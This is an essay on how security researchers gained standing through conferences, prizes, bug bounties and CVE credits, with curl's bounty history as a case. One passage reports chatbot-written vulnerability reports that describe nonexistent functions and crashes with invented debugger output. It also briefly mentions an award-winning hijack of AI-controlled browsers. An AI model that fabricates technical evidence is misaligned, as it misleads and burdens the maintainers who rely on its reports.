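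On 19 May 1998, seven members of L0pht testified to a Senate committee under their pseudonyms. They said any of them could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The New York Times Magazine and MTV covered the group, and the makers of Trivial Pursuit wrote a question about it. In January 2000, L0pht joined @stake, a security consultancy with $10 million in venture capital, and the group's members could give up their day jobs.

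Hackers had become influential partly by saying things in public that their new contracts as consultants forbade. @stake's clients wanted L0pht's skills but not its publicity, and Microsoft, now a client, demanded nondisclosure agreements covering what the consultants found. In September 2003 @stake fired its chief technology officer, Dan Geer, who had co-written a study arguing that Microsoft's dominance undermined security. The security company Symantec bought what remained of @stake the next year. Goerzen and Coleman write in *Hacking Security* that hackers more generally lost their "oppositional edge" as they entered the industry.

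People who knew L0pht disagree about whether it did good. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier told Fitzgerald that tools such as L0phtCrack are why software is more secure, since companies had previously pretended the flaws weren't real. Marcus Ranum, who is credited with the first commercial firewall product, thinks L0pht changed the industry for the worse by inspiring imitators who look for vulnerabilities almost as a form of blackmail. He holds this view even though he calls the members friends and his own company once hired them.

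Other pressures on Microsoft make this difficult to settle. Large customers had threatened to leave, and the ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 infected an estimated 10% of the world's computers. In January 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority. Goerzen and Coleman add that the dotcom boom, fear of the millennium bug and the attacks of 11 September 2001 all increased demand for security work. They doubt that employers would have treated hackers as credible experts then without the earlier campaign. Their argument is persuasive about why employers hired hackers, but it explains less about why the jobs existed. Interviews with people who entered the profession also reveal little about those who tried and failed.

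People other than the hackers did most of the repair work. After Gates's memo, Microsoft took thousands of engineers off product development to overhaul how it designed and built software, and the results took years to appear. In the 1990s, those engineers had incentives to put shipping features ahead of security. Billy Brackenridge, a program manager at the time, recalled that people whose features missed a release didn't get stock options.

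### From lawsuits to invitations

Companies' treatment of researchers improved unevenly. In July 1997, between the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences, Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's loudest critics. A Microsoft marketing director then told a trade newspaper that hackers "do a service". One guest called the dinner a good first effort, but another, Zatko, wanted to walk out after about seven minutes.

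Eight years later, Cisco went to court to stop a talk by Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS). Lynn planned to explain at Black Hat how an attacker could exploit the operating system of Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Cisco employees cut the 20-page presentation out of the printed conference materials and destroyed more than 2,000 CDs that contained it. ISS cancelled the talk, and Lynn was expected to speak on another subject, but he resigned and gave much of the original talk.

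Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat on 27 July 2005 for infringing copyright, misappropriating trade secrets and breaking a contract, according to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005). The case ended with a permanent injunction against discussing the presentation further. Black Hat later described three months of dealing with lawyers and a court-ordered forensic wipe of its copies. But Lynn had finished the talk by showing the audience a résumé and asking for work, Schneier (2005) reported in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*. Cisco's rival Juniper later hired Lynn (CRN, *Cisco's Black Hat Nemesis Hired By Rival Juniper*).

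Microsoft was already trying the opposite approach. In March 2005 it invited hackers to its headquarters for the first BlueHat, a two-day meeting where they broke its products in front of its staff. *Microsoft meets the hackers* (Fried, 2005) describes several hundred engineers falling silent as the visitors lured a Windows laptop onto a malicious wireless network. The second meeting, that October, drew more than 1,000 employees, including two of the company's most senior executives, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Welcomes Hackers* (2005). Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake, ran BlueHat.

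Microsoft (2007) wrote in a blog post that an engineer can read about security problems and remain detached, but that having someone break their product in front of a few hundred colleagues is "a real catalyst for change". Microsoft also hoped hackers would discover that it had capable engineers who cared about customers. It therefore used BlueHat both to frighten its engineers and to improve their reputation among hackers. Still, the visiting hackers gave the demonstrations and the engineers mostly watched.

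Some of the old hostility remains. In May 2026, after the researcher Nightmare Eclipse disclosed several unpatched Windows vulnerabilities, Microsoft published a blog post that many in the field read as a legal threat. This Week in Security's *Microsoft wins 'lamest vendor' at Pwnie Awards 2026* (2026) reports an allegation that the company had ignored the researcher's attempts to contact it privately. Professionals can now expect invitations from large software companies, but how well a company receives them depends a good deal on whether they agree to its timetable for disclosure.

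### What the stage rewards

Jeff Moss founded both DEF CON, a hacker gathering, and Black Hat, a more corporate conference. In September 1998 the Los Angeles Times article *A Surprising New Disguise for Computer Hackers* described one of Moss's conferences, where tickets cost $995 and hackers mixed with military officers and chief executives. Moss told the paper that people used to do this work because they loved it, and that now they could also be paid for it.

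Security conferences suit new research that a speaker can demonstrate to an audience. Microsoft (2005) said it started BlueHat because its staff had learned that researchers disclosed cutting-edge work and formed relationships at conferences. In their famous talks, Zatko presented a new way to get into Windows passwords and Lynn a new way to exploit routers, and the audience could judge each result for itself. For an employer in the room, a talk like that is better evidence of skill than a résumé.

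Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative runs Pwn2Own, a contest first held in Vancouver in 2007 that challenges contestants to break into widely used products through previously unknown vulnerabilities. Winners keep the device and receive cash. The Berlin contest of May 2026 paid out $1.3 million, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026), including $100,000 for two flaws that together compromised Microsoft's SharePoint. The prizes are for working exploits, and contestants get nothing extra for a patch. The result is also good advertising. The security company STAR Labs has a web page about finishing second in Berlin, with the names of its five researchers at the top.

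The Pwnie Awards, founded in 2007, are the closest thing the field has to a prize awarded by peers. Their judges are well-known researchers and past winners. *Pwnie Awards 2009* (Sotirov, 2009) announced nine categories. Two were for bugs, one was for "mass 0wnage" (taking over a great many machines), and others mocked vendors, hype and failure. None was for defence. *Pwnies Nominations* (Pwnie Awards, 2025) defines eleven categories, of which five honour bugs or attacks and, again, none is reserved for defence. Two of the definitions mention defenders, who are eligible for "epic achievement", along with others including journalists and trolls, and are among the intended targets of "most epic fail".

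Defenders have still won some prizes, always in categories open to anyone. In 2011 the prize for innovative research went to Piotr Bania for a method of protecting the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. That year's lifetime award went to the PaX Team, whose changes to Linux make memory flaws harder to exploit. In 2017 Federico Bento won for finally getting an old attack on Unix terminals fixed, a rare prize for a repair. The 2024 award for epic achievement was for the discovery of a back door hidden in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A few other winners could arguably count as defenders, such as the author of a code-analysis program that both attackers and defenders use. Even if they are included, defensive work has won only a small fraction of the prizes given over nearly two decades.

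The 2026 results are more lopsided. *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (Cimpanu, 2026) lists eight categories that reward technical merit, and attacks won all eight. Only one of the 22 entries named in those categories was plainly not an attack, and it was a tool for finding vulnerabilities. The prize for AI security research went to a way of hijacking web browsers controlled by AI. V4bel, a researcher who won two awards that night, wrote that the Pwnie was probably the award that motivated them most, which suggests that the prize can affect what at least one very able person works on.

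### Stages for defenders

Some organisers have tried to give defenders their own venues. The BSides events began in Las Vegas in 2009 as an outlet for talks that the larger conferences had no room for, and volunteers now run them in many cities. They aren't specifically defensive, but smaller programmes with local speakers give routine work a better chance of being presented. Blue Team Village, which opened at DEF CON in 2018 for people who detect and respond to attacks, more directly addresses Goldfarb's complaint about the lack of gatherings for defenders. High attendance alone wouldn't show that it has raised defenders' standing, because the main programme could stay the same. Better evidence would be defenders receiving job offers or invitations to the main programme because they spoke there.

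Prizes for defenders exist too. In 2016 the publisher O'Reilly created awards for "defensive security heroes" and gave them to a researcher, a defender and a project. The Zero Day Initiative, which organises Pwn2Own, began honouring software companies in 2024. Its *Introducing the Vanguard Awards* (2024) names Adobe as the winner for the best security advisories. The award recognises part of the work of fixing software, but it goes to a company rather than to the people who wrote the advisories.

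The news site The Hacker News introduced its 2026 Cybersecurity Stars Awards by observing that good security work is mostly "invisible by design". An independent panel chose winners in 95 subcategories, which cover companies and products as well as people. With so many prizes, each one can't mean very much. The Pwnies have far fewer categories, and they have more prestige because researchers already admire the judges. An award for defenders would probably need judges whom defenders admire as much, and a way for those judges to see work that defenders often can't show to outsiders.

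### Recruitment or ranking?

Conferences may have drawn attackers' talent into defence, and the later careers of L0pht's members support this reading. Zatko directed security research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and later ran security at Twitter. In 2023 the US government's cybersecurity agency hired him to advise on building safer products. Wysopal helped write early policies for responsible disclosure. Conferences also brought in people who had never felt at home in the underground. Goerzen and Coleman name Snyder and Katie Moussouris, who both took the hackers' methods into large institutions.

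How much defensive work gained from recruiting these people depends on what they would otherwise have done. L0pht's members were already law-abiding programmers and shop assistants, and Wysopal recalls a temptation to misuse the skills but a stronger wish to be helpful. Conferences drew people like them from the rest of the software industry rather than from crime, so defence still gained, but less than it would have by recruiting criminals. Nobody has counted how many recruits came from each group.

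The other reading is that conferences entrenched a ranking with attack at the top. Secret societies of hackers were already competing to control the most computers in the 1980s, so conferences can't have invented the ranking. But they attached salaries, prize money and corporate sponsors to it, and made it visible to newcomers who had never belonged to the underground. The ranking has also lasted, since the Pwnies' categories in 2025 were recognisably those of 2009, although the industry had come to employ far more defenders. Academic security conferences also favour attack, so hacker culture is probably not the only cause.

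Both readings are partly right, because the reward that recruits people also tells them what to aim for. The first better explains how finding flaws became a profession. The second seems closer to the truth for fixing and building, since the same events offered little to someone who had only repaired things. Most of the exceptions started out breaking software. Wysopal and Christien Rioux, another L0pht member, later founded Veracode, which checks customers' software for flaws automatically, and by 2007 they had raised $19.5 million. L0pht's public attacks had already made both founders well known by the time Rioux told Fitzgerald that the days of flinging mud over the internet about vulnerabilities were over.

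## What did bug bounties reward?

Black Hat and the Pwnies can honour only a few people a year, whereas anyone with a computer can try for a bug bounty. Over about thirty years, bounties gave thousands of people a lawful way to earn money from an attacker's skills. But companies paid only for confirmed flaws, not for the weeks a hunter spent finding nothing, and the standard offer didn't cover writing a patch.

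### How a report becomes a payment

A company that opens a bounty publishes a table of rewards and a scope, which lists the products outsiders may attack and the kinds of flaw that qualify. Google's table sets a maximum reward for each type of flaw, with higher maximums for more important services. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic study of bounties, someone who finds a way to run their own code on Google Search can earn $101,010. Google's reviewers decide the actual sum. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that the reviewers consider the quality of the report and any limits on the attack.

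Staff then triage each report, checking whether the flaw is real, within scope and new, and grading its severity. Most reports to Google fail at this stage. If two hunters report the same flaw, the company normally pays only the first. Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that slow repairs make duplicate reports more likely, because other people can keep finding a flaw until somebody fixes it.

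Public programmes are open to everyone, and private ones only to people the company invites. On HackerOne, one of the two largest platforms that run bounties for other companies, public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but roughly ten times as many invalid reports. That helps explain why 79% of programmes there were private in the last figures Sridhar and Ng had.

Platforms keep a reputation score for each hunter. Valid reports raise it, and a high score brings invitations to private programmes, where many hunters expect less competition. This is hard on beginners. Hunters interviewed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) said that companies don't take people without a reputation seriously, but hunters usually build one by getting companies to accept their reports.

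After a company fixes a flaw, the hunter may want to publish an account of it. Companies often negotiate over the timing and wording, and private programmes usually require a nondisclosure agreement.

### From Netscape to the Pentagon

In 1983 the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. Few companies copied the idea. Netscape revived it in 1995, offering cash and merchandise to people who found security flaws in a test version of its web browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began paying $500 for critical flaws in 2004.

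Mozilla relied on volunteers, and its staff argued about why someone who reported a flaw should get $500 when someone who fixed a bug or added a feature got nothing. In Fisher's (2021) oral history, *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, Lucas Adamski, who directed security engineering at Mozilla, explains that criminals would buy a flaw but nobody would buy an unsolicited feature. Fixers had nothing to sell on the black market, so a bounty meant to compete with that market went to finders.

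Hunters could also sell flaws lawfully to brokers such as iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, which passed them to the companies responsible. A hunter who didn't sell had little personal reason to report anything. Charlie Miller, who won the Pwn2Own contest four times, once prepared two exploits for Apple's Safari browser and then learned that the rules allowed only one win. He told nobody about the second and won with it a year later, and Safari's users were vulnerable to it the whole time. Miller and two other researchers later announced at a conference that there would be "No More Free Bugs".

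Google started paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, and Facebook followed in 2011. Facebook had just paid for 52 professional penetration tests in a year, which found about 80 vulnerabilities. Its bounty opened on a Friday and had produced about 300 confirmed vulnerabilities by Monday morning, according to Alex Rice in the second part of the oral history, Fisher's *Uprising in the Valley* (2021). Rice later co-founded the bug bounty company HackerOne, so he has an interest in the story. Some hunters may also have known about flaws before the bounty opened, so the weekend count is probably higher than they could have reached with new finds alone.

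Microsoft resisted bounties for longer. In 2008 one of its executives said publicly that the company would never pay for vulnerability information while he worked there. Katie Moussouris, then a security strategist at Microsoft, first made a financial case for them. She calculated that at $5,000 a flaw, Microsoft could cover three versions each of Windows, Office and Internet Explorer for less than $1.9 million, less than it spent on one emergency patch. This did not persuade her superiors, because outsiders already sent the company several hundred thousand reports a year for free.

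Moussouris then looked at where the reports came from. The Zero Day Initiative, a broker, gave Microsoft its flaws for free but published the details after 120 days, so flaws that came through brokers had a deadline Microsoft didn't set. Microsoft's security leadership agreed to pay for direct reports if Moussouris could show that brokers were sending more reports than researchers were. She needed at least two years of data to prove a trend, and she eventually found one in Internet Explorer.

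Microsoft launched its bounty in June 2013. In the first thirty days, it received 18 reports of medium- or high-severity flaws in the test version of Internet Explorer 11 for less than $28,000, and the drift towards brokers reversed. This is Moussouris's own account, published by her company, Luta Security, in *Celebrating 10 Years of Microsoft's Bug Bounties* (2023), but it says specifically that the executives changed their minds because Microsoft was already getting the flaws and could pay to hear about them first.

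Companies without Microsoft's staff had more basic worries. Around 2012, Casey Ellis asked customers why they didn't invite people on the internet to test their systems. They said they weren't sure they trusted hackers, might not be able to fix everything, and had no idea how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. Ellis founded Bugcrowd in response. HackerOne's founders included three Dutch testers who had found a flaw in each of 100 technology companies and had struggled to get most of them to listen. The platforms handled invitations and payments, and did triage for an extra fee.

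In 2016 the US Department of Defense ran "Hack the Pentagon", the American government's first bug bounty. In *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) treat it as the moment when bounties became respectable. According to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, nine of the ten largest American technology companies now have a bounty program.

### What companies got for the money

Bounties were cheap. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of payments by the two browser makers:

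| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average per bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched vulnerabilities that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Network Computing reported that Chrome's bounties cost $485 a day and Firefox's cost $658. The researchers estimated that one developer on a browser security team cost around $500 a day. That developer would have needed to find about 167 qualifying flaws a year to match Chrome's bounty hunters, or about 63 to match Firefox's. The comparison somewhat favours bounties because it counts only the rewards, not the wages of the people who read the reports. A salaried developer can also repair flaws and redesign the product. Even so, the gap is too large for these costs to close easily, and it exists because hunters aren't paid for searches that fail.

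Whether higher rewards bring in more flaws is a separate matter. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for its most important services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 vulnerabilities from 487 people. They measured the response as an elasticity:

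η = percentage change in flaws reported per month / percentage change in average reward paid

Reports of all kinds rose from about 37 a month to about 50. Average rewards rose much faster, so η was only about 0.2, meaning that doubling pay would bring in about 20% more flaws. In the most important services, however, confirmed flaws rose 900%, from one every three months to more than three a month, while average pay rose 124%, giving an η of 7.2.

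The second result rests on only about 26 flaws, and its margin of error runs from 2 to 32. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud services in October 2024, which may have drawn some of the extra reports. But two Google programmes that kept the same reward tables saw no significant change. The money seems to have directed people towards particular targets much more than it increased how much they found overall. It had no clear effect on the share of flaws that were severe.

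Sridhar and Ng found a similarly weak overall response on HackerOne, estimating an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 from more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes between August 2014 and January 2020. A company's revenue and fame made little difference to the number of valid reports it received, and programmes received fewer as they aged. One of the two researchers worked at HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in persuading small companies that they can afford a bounty.

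Sridhar and Ng conclude that hunters care mostly about things other than money. That doesn't quite follow, because a hunter who badly wants the higher reward may still find nothing if the easy flaws have gone. The decline of older programmes fits this explanation. Sridhar and Ng also had no measure of severity or scope, so they couldn't have seen a shift towards important targets like the one Google got.

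A bounty may also protect a company by diverting people who would otherwise attack it. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a race in which the company and the hackers all search for the same flaw, and each one's chance of finding it first depends on its share of the total effort. A hacker who finds it either takes the reward or misuses the flaw, whichever pays more. In this model, a bounty can be worthwhile even if hackers search inefficiently, because a large enough reward persuades some of them to report a flaw they would otherwise misuse. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Some people, such as Miller, would neither report a flaw for nothing nor give it to a criminal, which suggests that the choice is often between reporting a flaw and keeping quiet about it.

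### Who earned it

Google paid $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, according to the same study. Microsoft paid $13.8 million to about 345 people in the year to June 2023, and more than $60 million in the first ten years of its bounty program. HackerOne's customers had paid $100 million by May 2020, half of it in the preceding year.

Google's total averages about $24,000 per person, but few hunters earn close to that. The top 7% of hunters on HackerOne submitted nearly 40% of the valid reports. Recipients of Chrome or Firefox bounties had typically received only one. Of the 115 hunters who told Akgul and colleagues their yearly income from bounties, 90 earned less than $30,000 and 12 earned at least $75,000. More than half the people in that survey spent under ten hours a week on bounty hunting, so these are mostly part-time earnings.

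Akgul and colleagues wanted to know what hunters get from the work besides money. They asked 56 hunters to list the benefits and difficulties, had 159 rate each item, and interviewed 24. From the ratings they calculated a worth for each item, such that the chance of a hunter ranking item a above item b is:

worth of a / (worth of a + worth of b)

Money had a worth of 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and reputation 0.048. A hunter would therefore put money above learning only 53% of the time, but above reputation 80% of the time. Reputation's low worth surprised the researchers and seems to contradict the idea that people break software for admiration. But they defined reputation as platform points and a following, and listed career opportunities separately, at 0.091. Hunters may care a good deal about what employers think even if they care little about their score. The survey also mainly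 reached people who were already hunting for bounties, so it may have missed those who work only for prestige, who may prefer conferences.

The worst difficulties were slow or missing replies, followed by disputes over how severe a flaw was and how much it was worth. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. One said that a bad experience reporting a flaw makes exploiting one more tempting.

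Ellis and Stevens argue in *Bounty Everything* (2022) that such complaints follow from the way companies organise the work. From interviews with hunters, they describe piecework in which a company pays for each flaw, on terms it sets, but not for the time spent searching. Bounty programmes are open to people everywhere but don't offer the job security and access that a company's own security staff have. Ellis and Stevens worry that cheap outside labour lets companies keep releasing unfinished products and leave others to find the mistakes.

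Bounties can be worth more to hunters than their dollar value suggests, because hunters tend to live in less wealthy countries, where a dollar buys more, according to Moussouris and a fellow expert in Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs*. This can be read as exploitation or as an unusually open labour market, and hunters' accounts support both readings. In BusinessThink's *When computer hackers turn out to be the good guys*, a full-time hunter named Shah described earning $1,500 from PayPal for eight hours' work, but also spending many hours finding nothing. Interviewees in Akgul and colleagues' study liked choosing their hours and learning from other people's published reports, and eight had made contacts who helped their careers, but four kept a full-time job because bounty income was too irregular.

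The insecurity is real, but how much it matters depends on whether someone relies on bounties for income. A student or salaried programmer gets paid to practice, while someone who needs bounties to pay rent can go a month without income if a report goes unanswered. Ellis and Stevens's case is stronger for the second group, which the survey suggests is smaller.

Running a bounty programme also took work that the reward table didn't show. Plantin and Hurel interviewed 13 people who managed such programmes and found four hidden jobs: attracting good hunters, filtering bad reports, finding whoever in the company was responsible for the flawed product, and negotiating over publication. Dealing with product owners could be the most awkward, because they denied that a flaw was serious or said that it belonged to a colleague. One manager compared the conversation to telling parents that "they have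 an ugly baby". Managers also had to absorb hunters' anger, and one company sent its team on a course designed by a former hostage negotiator. Most of the managers still enjoyed the work, particularly meeting hackers. A bounty gave the finder money and sometimes a public write-up, while the engineer who had to repair the product first heard of the flaw as a complaint.

### When reports became cheap

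curl's bounty, which began in April 2019, was for years a good example of the system working. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each, and the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that Microsoft had helped to start with $100,000. More than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The maintainers had been reading six or seven reports for each real flaw, and now they were reading more than twenty.

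Many of the new reports came from people who had asked a chatbot to find a vulnerability and sent in whatever it wrote. Stenberg's (2026) slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* show one that described a function that didn't exist and a crash that didn't happen, with invented output from a debugging tool as proof. Stenberg also complained that reports written by humans had got worse, and that some reporters would argue at length for their finding but never help with a fix.

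Suppose that a chatbot can write a plausible report in a few minutes and that one in fifty earns $1,150. Each report is then worth $23 on average to the sender, who loses nothing if it is wrong, even though the maintainers lose hours. Economic models of bounties can leave out this problem. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, for example, assumes that submitting and patching a vulnerability cost nothing.

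curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026. Some people suggested charging reporters a small entry fee instead, which would have made bad reports costly to their senders. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee might put off people with real flaws to report.

It isn't certain that the payments caused the flood of reports. Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects with bounties on HackerOne, had no meaningful rise in reports over the same year. Reports to curl did drop substantially after the payments ended, but the project moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, and the inconvenience may have put people off. The project went back to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

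Reports then began to climb again, and this time they were good, although none of the senders could expect payment from curl. By the middle of the year curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's post *The pressure*. His weekly letter of 24 October 2026 records about ten a day over one October weekend and the days after it. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) no longer accepts the word "slop" for AI-assisted reports, because they are typically accurate, though much too long.

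Bounties made sense when finding a flaw took a skilled person days of work and they needed an incentive to do it. AI tools have reduced that work so much that people now search without being paid by the project, whether from curiosity, for credit or to advertise a product, as AISLE did. Several people also run the same tools and find the same flaws, so a programme that pays only the first reporter rewards whoever runs the tool first.

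Other programmes also cut back during the year. The Internet Bug Bounty paused in March. Google's open-source programme stopped accepting product vulnerabilities on 1 October, and GitHub restructured its own bounty. As of December 2026, curl's policy is still to offer no rewards. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) expected the flood of reports to continue for at least several more months.

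Bounties are growing elsewhere, particularly for AI products. HackerOne's *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* counts 1,121 programmes that covered AI or received a valid report about it, and says that the inclusion of AI in programmes' scope rose by 270% in a year. HackerOne sells these programmes, and the count includes existing bounties that added an AI feature to their scope. Still, a large company can pay for triage, restrict a programme to hunters it trusts, and treat the rewards as a minor expense. A handful of maintainers can't easily do any of this, so a flood of reports that is a nuisance to a large company can end a small project's bounty.

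### Reports, recruits and respectability

Bug bounties clearly brought in reports, and for most of the period they did so cheaply. Google's experience suggests that they could also direct hunters to the places where a flaw would do the most harm. By 2026 curl was getting more reports than it could handle even though it paid for none, so bounties may no longer add much, at least for widely used open-source software.

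The evidence on whether bounties brought new people into the field is more mixed. When Google raised its rewards, the number of newcomers each month hardly changed, and most newcomers never found a valid flaw. But a small group of very productive people did arrive. Google was the only large company to raise its rewards at the time, so some of them may have moved from other companies' programmes, which would have added no one to the field. However, Sridhar and Ng found no significant fall in reports to existing programmes when new ones opened. Bounties probably did add people to the field, though fewer than the number of registered hunters suggests.

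Some bug hunters made careers of the work. Pedram Amini had posted a few flaws on Bugtraq as a student when iDefense wrote to advertise its new programme. Amini asked who would check the reports, learned that iDefense had no one to do it, and took that job, the first after university.

Bug bounties made hackers respectable more by inviting their reports than by paying them well. Dino Dai Zovi, one of the researchers behind "No More Free Bugs", explains in Fisher's oral history that people who sent unsolicited reports had risked being sued. A bounty meant that the company had asked for the report, said what could be tested and entered into something like a contract. Sixteen of the hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues considered bounties risky without safe harbour, and one valued safe harbour as public acknowledgement that "these hackers are good-guy hackers". Companies could have offered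 that protection without paying, and many now do through disclosure policies. But the payments made the change more visible, especially once the Pentagon was making them.

Yahoo's early thank-you gifts suggest that some finders also wanted professional recognition. Ramses Martinez, who ran the team that handled outside reports, began by personally paying for T-shirts to send to people, then added gift certificates for those who already had the shirt. Some people asked for a letter to show a boss or client, and Martinez wrote those too.

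## What did CVE numbers and named credit change?

A finder could show a letter from Yahoo to one boss or client as evidence of their work. A CVE number can serve as similar evidence in public because anyone can look it up, although the people who proposed the CVE list wanted it for bookkeeping.

### One flaw under three names

In the late 1990s MITRE, a nonprofit that gives the US government technical support, ran security tools from many vendors on its own network and wanted to combine their results. Mann and Christey (1999) explain in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* that this was laborious because different sources gave the same flaw different names. For example, intruders could get into NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, by guessing file identifiers. One database called this flaw "nfs-guess" and a rival scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check".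 CERT/CC had covered it, along with other flaws, in an advisory named after the patches. MITRE's staff had to read the descriptions to work out that all three sources meant the same flaw. They also couldn't tell how many NFS flaws existed, because one scanner had 13 tests for them, one database returned 20 entries, and another returned 4.

Matching every pair of n databases takes n(n − 1)/2 sets of cross-references, or 45 for ten databases. If each database refers to one shared list, ten sets are enough. Mann and Christey wanted the list to hold only a unique name and a description for each flaw, because every further field would give people something else to disagree about. They pointed out that chemists had a plain list of the elements more than 80 years before the periodic table. Their proposal had no field for the name of the person who found the flaw.

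MITRE published the CVE list in September 1999, and security companies immediately announced compatible products, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). But Marcus Ranum, the firewall pioneer who disliked L0pht's influence, said his team probably wouldn't adopt the names without huge demand, since it would first have to add more than 500 entries. Doty (1999) quotes his message in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*.

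### How a flaw gets a number

MITRE no longer assigns every CVE number itself. *Never Emitted* (Syed, 2026) reports that there were 543 "numbering authorities" by August 2026. Most are software makers that number the flaws in their own products, as curl does.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, the authority whose remit best fits a flaw gets the first opportunity to assign it a number. That authority, usually the product's maker, can reserve a number while the flaw is still private and publish the record later. If the maker isn't an authority, the finder can go to an authority of last resort, such as MITRE or CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues (2025) found in *Confusing Value with Enumeration* that such requests get little or no verification, so a finder can obtain a number without contacting the maintainers.

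The published record must identify the affected product and versions, describe the flaw and link to a public reference. A severity score, a timeline and credits are optional. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, then copies the record and adds its own analysis, including a severity score. Most scanning tools read the NVD copy.

### From index entry to credential

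Software makers thanked finders in their advisories, and some kept halls of fame, but these credits were scattered across company websites. A common numbering system let finders list work on many companies' products in one line of a CV. Syed notes that for researchers without an institution, the CVE record is often the only lasting trace of their work that others can cite.

Other people can add up the credits too. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, runs a page called *Contributors* that lists 28,102 credited people and organisations with the number of advisories for each. The count is rough because each spelling of a name is listed as a separate contributor. For example, one AI coding tool appears as both "Codex GPT-5.5" and "Codex (GPT-5.5)".

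The best evidence that CVE numbers carry prestige comes from universities. Schloegel and colleagues searched the papers of four leading security conferences and found that 10.7% mentioned a CVE in 2010–2014 and 18.7% in 2020–2024. They also surveyed 103 people, most of them professors, and found that 71% try to get CVEs for the flaws they discover and 35% had seen reviewers ask for them. Among those who review papers, 68% said CVEs improve their impression of a paper. Yet 67% of all respondents thought CVEs should not affect whether a conference accepts a paper, and 54% wrongly believed that somebody always verifies a flaw before it gets a number.

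The survey also included an experiment in which half the respondents read an abstract about a technique that had found "several CVEs", and the other half read that it had found "several vulnerabilities". The two groups rated the work's real-world impact similarly. With only about fifty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. At one conference in 2024, however, published review summaries listed CVEs as a reason for accepting at least five of the 19 papers that claimed them. Reviewers may not respond much to the term itself but still find it useful when they have to justify a decision.

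Evidence about employers is much thinner. Schloegel and colleagues quote a complaint that people collect CVEs to "pad their resumes". The complaint suggests finders expect employers to value CVEs, but it doesn't show that employers do.

### Who the record can credit

In January 2022 the CVE Program's *Changes Coming to CVE Record Format JSON and CVE List Content Downloads* announced a new format with optional "credit for researchers". The format itself is more generous than that phrase suggests. The CVE Program's *CVE JSON record format* defines ten roles:

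| Part of the work | Roles |
|---|---|
| Discovery | finder, reporter, tool |
| Assessment and coordination | analyst, coordinator |
| Repair | remediation developer, remediation reviewer, remediation verifier |
| Anything else | sponsor, other |

A CVE record can credit by name the people who wrote, reviewed or tested a fix, but it has no specific role for whoever wrote the advisory. If no role is given, the default is "finder". People who build software are mostly left out, because a flaw that good design prevented never gets a CVE number.

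Syed checked how often the field is used, taking 4,889 records published in the summer of 2026. (The paper gives the period both as two weeks and as 1 June to 14 August. The number of records fits two weeks better.) Only 46.9% credited anyone at all. Policies differ sharply between authorities:

| Numbering authority | Records | Share with any credit |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 570 | 0% |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0% |
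| Linux | 416 | 0% |
| Red Hat | 143 | 57% |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 92% |
| WPScan | 342 | 100% |

Syed did not count credits by role, but at most 47% of these records name a fixer, because the rest credit no one. The true share is probably much lower.

The credit field in a CVE record can be empty even when the finder wanted credit. GitHub asks finders to accept a credit, records their role and displays the credit on its own advisory page, but leaves it out of the CVE record. In January 2023, someone asked GitHub to include credits in its downloadable advisory files. A staff member replied that doing so would have made the project two or three times as much work, and by August 2026 GitHub still hadn't added them. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a much smaller organisation, used free software to include credits in all 18 of its records that Syed examined.

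Even when an authority fills in the credit field, the name stays in the original record because NVD has no field for it. Syed looked up 43 credited records in NVD and found no names in any of them. Syed has been credited on CVE records and so has a personal interest, but published the data and scripts for others to check.

### Numbers for their own sake

Schloegel and colleagues followed up all 1,803 CVEs that researchers claimed as their own discoveries in 304 papers from 2020 to 2024. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 66% of the flaws. The other 34% included 15% whose records were still withheld and about 6% in software that nobody seemed to maintain, so the unconfirmed flaws weren't all bogus. Maintainers openly disputed 52 CVEs, or 3% of the total. Authorities that can assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's software had issued 49 of those 52.

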